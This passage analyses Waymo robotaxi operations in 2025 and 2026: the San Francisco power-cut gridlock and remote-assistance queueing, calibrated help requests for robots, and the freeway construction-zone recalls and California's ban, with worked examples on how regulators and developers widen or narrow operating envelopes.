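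Waymo (2026) later gave the Public Utilities Commission an account of the day. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, including records from its fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cope for several hours. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it. |
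| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers take longer. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 17:32 | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area of a fire. A Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews, and at 17:53 a dispatcher is still on hold. |
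| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of stopped robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. This is a count of stops, about two for each car in the area, though some accounts misreported it as more than 1,500 stranded cars. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so not all of them happened at dark signals. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, someone had to retrieve the car by hand in at least 63 cases.

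The city's emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. In an earlier incident, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

The robotaxis were not the only cause of the gridlock, and the city acknowledges that it cannot separate their effect from the power cut's. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks failed too, which may have cut some cars off from their assistants. Waymo blames the surge in requests. In Fortune (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman attributed the stoppages to an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. Tesla pointed out that its ride-hailing cars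 in the city finished all their trips that day, but those cars had human drivers on board.

### Forty assistants for a thousand cars

A small calculation shows how a fleet can go from no delays to a standstill in minutes. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis share 40 assistants, and every request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour. These requests keep about 17 assistants busy at a time, and the team could answer 2,400 an hour. If requests arrive independently, the hourly total has a standard deviation of only about 32. Roughly one request in a million has to wait, so a manager might well conclude from the records that the company employs too many assistants.

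Then the power fails, and the rate rises to 10,000 an hour, or one request for every six minutes that a car spends driving. Answering them all at once would require 167 assistants. At first the queue grows by about 127 cars a minute. It cannot do so for long, because a car that is waiting at a junction does not reach the next one and sends no further requests. After ten minutes more than 600 cars are standing still, and the system then settles into a new pattern:

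| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour if every car could keep driving | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Assistants needed to answer at once | 17 | 167 |
| Cars driving | 983 | 240 |
| Cars talking to an assistant | 17 | 40 |
| Cars waiting in the queue | 0 | 720 |
| Average wait | None | 18 minutes |

The assistants work nonstop and answer 40 requests a minute, yet three quarters of the fleet is stationary. In reality it would be worse, because stopped cars block other cars, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in pictures of the power cut. An assistant may then have to free them in a certain order, which is difficult if the system treats every request as a separate problem.

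The 40 assistants were a reasonable number for independent events. A surge to 10,000 is about 285 standard deviations above the normal hourly total, so a model that assumes independence would never predict it. But one power cut affects every car at once, as would an earthquake, a software fault or the first snow of winter.

Larger fleets can make this problem worse. Their requests fluctuate proportionally less, so they need proportionally fewer spare staff and have less reserve for emergencies. A company that allows for three standard deviations above average demand would employ 29 assistants for 1,000 cars but only about 206 for 10,000. If requests rose tenfold, the small fleet would need 5.7 times its staff and the large one 8.1 times.

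### What changed afterwards

Employing 167 assistants for an event that happens every few years would be expensive. In the invented fleet, the other options are to cut the number of requests by 76 per cent, to answer each in 14 seconds, or to have fewer cars on the road. Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out and tell its cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain as saying that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". An internal alert also reports any sudden rise in requests, and the company has introduced a triage system and more training for hotline staff.

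Because the requests have a common cause, marking the region lets one human decision replace hundreds of identical ones. It also removes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do without this check, although nobody outside the company knows how many of the crossings involved a human confirmation. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) relays an online report of Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping. The Alliance also notes that Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the response times and the number of cars that stalled while waiting for confirmation. At a hearing in March, Waymo again declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

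Other companies describe safeguards that would limit a queue. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, when needed, brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Aurora's trucks have to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Pulling off helps only if there is room, and a few hundred vehicles doing so at once would need a lot of it.

California's new rules deal with part of the problem. Since 1 July 2026, a company applying for a driverless testing permit for cars and light vans has had to certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer emergency services within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and on the vehicle's voice link. The company must also direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen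 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says violations can lead to restrictions or suspension.

The 30-second rule should be easy to meet if the hotline has its own staff. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours, roughly one every ten minutes, which two or three people could have answered. If the same staff also handle requests from the vehicles, a surge in those requests will delay the emergency calls too.

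The rules are looser for requests made by the vehicles themselves. A company must describe how it assigns these requests and how it decides how many assistants must be available, but it sets the number itself. It must also report each month on vehicles that became immobilised, including how long each one was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether others from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. The last item should help to reveal failures with a common cause. San Francisco wants regulators to also require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineering professor Missy Cummings likewise argued that the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

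### Calibrating requests for help

A machine that asks only when it is really unsure leaves more capacity for the cases that matter. One way to achieve this is to apply conformal calibration to the machine's choice of action. Suppose a delivery robot meets an obstacle on the pavement, and its model assigns a probability to each of three options. Developers collect past situations in which they know the right option, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that option. They then find the threshold q̂ in the same way as for an alarm. In operation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. With q̂ at 0.7, it keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3:

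| Wait | Pass on the left | Turn back | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Wait | Acts alone |
| 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | Wait, pass on the left | Asks |

With an error limit of 10 per cent, the options kept include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time, provided new situations resemble the old ones. The robot's unaided decisions may be less reliable. If it acts alone in 80 per cent of situations and all the errors fall among them, 12.5 per cent of its unaided decisions are wrong.

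The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but the robot then asks for help too often. If the model is overconfident and sometimes gives the right option a probability of only 0.04, q̂ may rise to 0.96. The robot then keeps all three options in both rows of the table and asks every time. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses this by improving the probabilities before calibration. It treats what the user wants and which behaviour would achieve it as separate questions. In its experiments, the resulting probabilities were better calibrated than those from step-by-step reasoning, and the robot asked for help less often while usually keeping the right option in the set.

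A slightly bad grasp can cause a failure twenty steps later, so correct individual choices do not guarantee that a long task succeeds. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore uses runs of complete tasks to calibrate the level of uncertainty at which a robot asks an expert. Suppose that asking when uncertainty reaches 0.4 leads to 4 failures in 200 runs, and waiting until 0.5 leads to 9. The 95 per cent upper confidence bounds on the failure rate are just under 5 per cent at 0.4 and almost 8 per cent at 0.5. Developers who can tolerate a 5 per cent failure rate would choose 0.4 and accept the extra requests.

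A robot can also learn from examples when to ask for help. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses controllers that generate an action as a series of small units, and measures the controller's uncertainty about each one. A second network tracks these measurements over time and triggers a request for help. This network was most reliable when people had labelled the training data in detail, though sparser labels were a practical alternative. The paper describes conformal prediction as a useful baseline but poorly suited to decisions that extend over time.

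A person's help is not always useful when a robot is uncertain, because the robot may be about to recover by itself or the person may have less knowledge than the robot. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) therefore trains a robot to predict whether an intervention would be useful. At each step, the robot either continues or asks for help, depending on whether its progress has stalled and how earlier requests turned out. It has to infer hidden factors, including the operator's expertise.

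The wording of a request also matters. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot modelled how its listener would understand a sentence and used a more specific one if a short description was ambiguous. The 2026 paper examines how people with different levels of knowledge about the scene or the robot's interface respond to the same request. Remote assistants first see the scene when the request arrives, so for them a clear question is probably worth a few extra words.

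All these methods calibrate one robot at a time, and none of them limits how many robots ask for help at once. A threshold that triggers requests in 1 per cent of normal situations may trigger them at almost every junction in a power cut, because the calibration data contained no power cut. Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they applied an existing threshold to unfamiliar tasks and half of all runs triggered an escalation.

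A fleet could reduce the problem by considering the expected wait when deciding whether to ask. Suppose a confirmation at a dark junction prevents €2 of harm on average, and every minute a car stands there costs other road users €1. Asking is worthwhile if the answer takes one minute. If the request also spends 18 minutes in a queue, asking costs €19, so the car should cross without asking if the evidence supports that, or otherwise park before it reaches the junction.

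## Narrowing, withdrawing and widening an envelope after deployment

If an operator's cars keep requesting help in the same conditions, the operator can stop sending them out in those conditions within hours, without retraining anything. Someone has to judge how much evidence is enough to support an operating envelope, and that judgment may change after an accident or a long period without one. The developer usually decides first, and a regulator can overrule that decision.

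Waymo narrowed, withdrew and widened its cars' envelope several times in 2026. Its decisions are unusually well documented because a US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The result is called a recall, although for a robotaxi it usually means a remote software update or a new restriction rather than a garage visit.

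### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove on. The error was therefore in the response to the flood, not its detection, because on faster roads the software could slow the car for a flood without stopping it.

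Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" for all 3,791 affected cars the same day. The new scope excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, and Waymo enforced it through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Four days later, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall. NHTSA treated the new scope as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final remedy.

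A restriction like this uses weather and location as a proxy for flooding. It doesn't depend on the car's perception, but it is imprecise. Suppose a city has 100 hours of heavy storms a year, and a fast road floods in 10 of them. The road also floods for one hour in dry weather, when a water main bursts. Keeping the cars off fast roads in every storm would keep them off this one for 90 hours when it is passable, and would still allow them on it during 1 of the 11 hours of flooding.

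In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restriction had evidently not solved the whole problem. It applied to faster roads, so it may not have covered some of those streets.

### Thirteen entries on three days

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, initially to a limited group of riders. Jacobs explains in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that cars on freeways don't have to deal with pedestrians or complex junctions but must make decisions faster. The table shows how the freeway part of the envelope changed over the following year.

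| Date | Event | Freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix | Wider |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six cars enter closed construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted until Waymo has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes with active construction in the Bay Area | Restricted from 19 May |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software | Still restricted |
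| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving | Wider |
| September | Waymo adds freeways in Austin | Wider |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California | Narrower from 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes | No change reported that day |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways | Suspended nationwide |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that closed the ramps to planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition alone would not correct the second error, because a car could recognise the cones and still drive between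 them to avoid another hazard.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Remote help is less useful at 70 miles per hour because of its delay, as the journalist Andrew Hawkins points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

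### What evidence justified reopening?

The recall filing lists the software changes but contains no test results and no criterion for returning to freeways. Waymo may have had good evidence, and its Safety Board did ask for more information on 1 June before deciding on the recall a week later. But outsiders cannot tell what the cars had to achieve before freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. The public return seems to have taken longer, since on 30 July Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, still expected the cars on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days".

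It would have been hard to confirm the remedy by ordinary driving, because the 13 entries fell on only three days in a period of 38. If such days occurred independently at that rate, the fleet would need about 38 days of normal freeway service without an entry to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. The true figure is uncertain because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the period. A supervised test with a hundredth of the fleet's freeway mileage would take about ten years, unless the testers sought out closures.

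The remedy proved insufficient. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes in about six weeks from 1 October. There were 13 entries in a slightly shorter period in spring, and the difference could easily be chance. The remedy may still have helped if the fleet drove many more freeway miles in autumn, but Waymo has not published the mileage. The reported figures also don't cover July to September, so they don't show whether the software worked well for three months before it began to fail.

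Waymo filed another recall on 19 November because its vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes. It attributed the entries to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June software may have corrected only the causes Waymo had found in the spring incidents. Engineers who develop a correction from 13 recordings need to test it on other closures.

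NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a second example, in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again before its lights had stopped flashing. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether that update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

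### Why the narrower restriction failed

On 6 November, Waymo changed its scope of operation to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, Infobae reports, three cars drove through sections that road crews had marked off with cones. There were no collisions or injuries.

Keeping cars off freeways altogether is easier to enforce than keeping them away from closures, though it removes many miles that they could have driven safely. The operator needs only a map of the freeways, which rarely changes. To avoid closures, the operator has to know where every closure is, or the car has to recognise it on arrival. Road crews can start early, move their cones or work somewhere missing from the schedule.

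Withdrawal can also move risk elsewhere. A trip that avoids the freeway takes the car through more junctions and past more pedestrians. If surface streets had twice as many injury crashes per mile as freeways, a detour of the same length would double the expected injury crashes for that part of the trip. A complete withdrawal makes sense if the danger on the freeway is large or unknown, but it is not necessarily safer.

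### California's ban and Waymo's reply

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The order restricts the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. The DMV cited the three cars near Burlingame and an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

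*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets on the same day but continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. To end the ban, the company has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. In late November, both the ban and the nationwide suspension were still in force.

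Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries and that safety is the foundation of its work. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's figures of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but that the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data.

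This record is good evidence that the cars are safe on average, but weak evidence about closed lanes. They make up so little of the driving that a serious problem in that part of the envelope would barely change the average. If 1 mile in 10,000 were in a closed lane and the crash rate there were 100 times the rate elsewhere, closed lanes would raise the overall rate by only about 1 per cent.

The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that the entries were safe. If the 11 autumn entries were independent and equally dangerous, an injury rate of almost one in four would still be compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence. Workers in these zones are on foot, often within a few metres of the lane. The record shows that the company's corrections had not worked well enough, but it does not establish that Waymo's cars are worse in this respect than human drivers, who also drive into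 construction zones, because none of the published figures compare the two.

### The regulator's powers

The California DMV can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an *imminent hazard*. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury if operations continue during an investigation. The DMV can therefore act before anyone is hurt and before it knows the cause. The regulations give no figure for "substantial", so the DMV has to judge each case.

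The DMV can limit the number of cars in an area, the places and types of road they may use, the weather they may drive in or their hours of operation. It can also require a person on board. The department's April announcement also mentions limits on speed. These powers let it remove the part of an ODD that has caused problems without stopping the whole service, as it did with freeways.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure for restricting commercial services. The department normally gives 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can act without that delay if a hazard is imminent. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction applies in the meantime. The department must lift the restriction if the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem and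 the department is satisfied.

The same regulations let the DMV immediately suspend vehicles with an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Because Waymo's flood recall began with only an interim remedy, the department could arguably have used this power in the spring. Suspending vehicles for every open recall would be blunt, and might discourage companies from filing recalls early.

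Police, firefighters and dispatchers can narrow the envelope themselves through *emergency geofencing*, the rule that a company must direct its cars out of an area within two minutes of an official message. The restriction lasts as long as the official specifies. But the regulations define an emergency as sudden and unexpected, so this power probably does not cover planned roadworks like those in Phoenix.

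### Which changes need permission

A company can narrow its own ODD whenever it likes. To widen it, the company has to apply for an amended permit if the change is on a list in the California regulations:

| Change | On the list? |
|---|---|
| Another type of road | Yes |
| Another geographic area | Yes |
| Removing a restriction recorded in the permit, such as one on heavy rain | Yes |
| Different days or hours | Yes |
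| Another vehicle model | Yes |
| Raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour | Yes |
| Raising the top speed by 15 miles per hour or less | No |
| Retraining a network | No |
| Ending a voluntary pause | No |

Under the speed rule, the braking car's developers could raise its limit by 15 miles per hour, from 25 metres per second to 31.7. Its braking distance on a dry road would then grow from 45 metres to 72, which is further than its camera can detect a stationary vehicle in low sun.

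Retraining weakens the evidence from earlier miles, but the list of changes that need approval covers only where, when and how fast the vehicles drive, how automated they are, and which models are used. However, requiring approval for every update could delay an urgent correction by weeks, and the regulations separately require companies to certify that they will make updates needed for safety.

A company can end a voluntary pause on its own judgement because its permit is unchanged, but it has to convince the DMV before resuming operations that the department has restricted. The ban thus moved the decision about when Waymo's evidence is good enough from the company to the DMV, but the regulations do not specify what that evidence must show. The department may approve a wider permit if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations do not define, as the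 legal blog Inside Global Tech points out.

### Aviation and the United Nations rules

Aviation authorities control changes to a design more tightly. European law classes changes to a certified aircraft as minor or major, and a major change needs approval from EASA. Retraining a network with an important safety function would probably count as major. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US authority kept the aircraft out of service from March 2019 to November 2020, and lifted the order only after new software, revised pilot training and its own test flights. Waymo's first freeway restriction after the May incidents, which were far less serious, lasted 37 days.

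Europe's specific rules for machine learning in aircraft are still being drafted. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It concerns systems that learn from data and assist people or work with them as a team. Neither this proposal nor the June 2026 one on reinforcement learning is binding while it is a draft.

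The aviation standards body EUROCAE and SAE International have worked together on ED-324/ARP6983, a standard process for developing and certifying machine-learning components. It was still a draft when EASA published NPA 2025-07. A common process would help a manufacturer show what it had changed and which tests it had repeated, but the manufacturer could follow it correctly and still choose an envelope that is too wide.

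The first global rules on automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, do not set how many incident-free miles would justify widening a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The rules take two forms. One is a regulation under a 1958 agreement, and it cannot take effect before the end of December 2026 because member countries have six months to object after formal notice. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country has to turn it into national law.

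### Widening in small steps

California requires a company that wants to widen the ODD of an ordinary robotaxi to update its safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles across the intended domain. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 250,000 miles. Suppose a robotaxi passes a freeway closure every 1,000 miles. In 25,000 miles it passes 25, and if it enters none of them, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that it would enter fewer than about one in nine. The mileage requirement is useful for finding common problems, but it provides little evidence about closures.

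A developer could instead count the condition that caused the trouble and set the pass mark before the test. With invented figures, a plan for returning to freeways might have three stages:

| Stage | Closures passed without an entry | Upper bound on the chance of entering one |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver on board | 300 | 1% |
| 50 driverless cars without passengers | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 500 cars with passengers | 30,000 | 0.01% |

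A single entry would end the stage and return the fleet to the previous stage. Each stage limits how much harm an error can do before the developers have evidence for the next stage. The bounds hold only if the closures are varied and the developers count each one once. If 50 cars pass the same closure, they provide little more evidence than one car, because they all run the same software. The shared software probably explains why several cars went wrong on the same day in April and again in May.

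Setting the criteria in advance also protects developers from fooling themselves. Suppose an ineffective patch has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tries five such patches, the chance that at least one passes is 23 per cent. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how many attempts to allow, and report the failures as well as the success.

Such a plan needs an independent record of when cars enter construction zones, because a car that fails to detect a zone won't report entering it. The operator could compare the cars' routes with the road authority's closure records, or ask road crews to report every incident. Widening the envelope in small steps can also miss interactions between conditions, such as rain, worn tyres and low sun, if each step changes only one of them.

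The main objection to such caution is that cars meet some conditions only in service. A 25,000-mile test, for example, would probably include no flooded underpass. Other events are so odd that developers are unlikely to plan tests for them. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's hand signals, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

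Delay can also cause deaths if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Suppose people cause one injury crash per million miles and the robotaxis cause 82 per cent fewer. Every million miles of driving that a developer postpones then leads to 0.82 additional injury crashes. This argument is strong where the cars already have a good record but weaker for a new part of the envelope, because the developer does not yet know whether that record carries over to the new conditions.

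The objection is much weaker for freeway construction. Road authorities schedule many closures in advance, so a company can send supervised cars to dozens of them every week instead of waiting for its customers to encounter them. A developer has to operate to learn about conditions nobody has thought of, but it can choose how many cars to expose. Suppose each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of an incident caused by an unknown hazard. A fleet of 4,500 would have its first incident after about five hours on average, and a fleet of 50 after 20 days. If the company then needs a day to respond, the large fleet would have four or five more incidents during that day, while the small one would probably have none.
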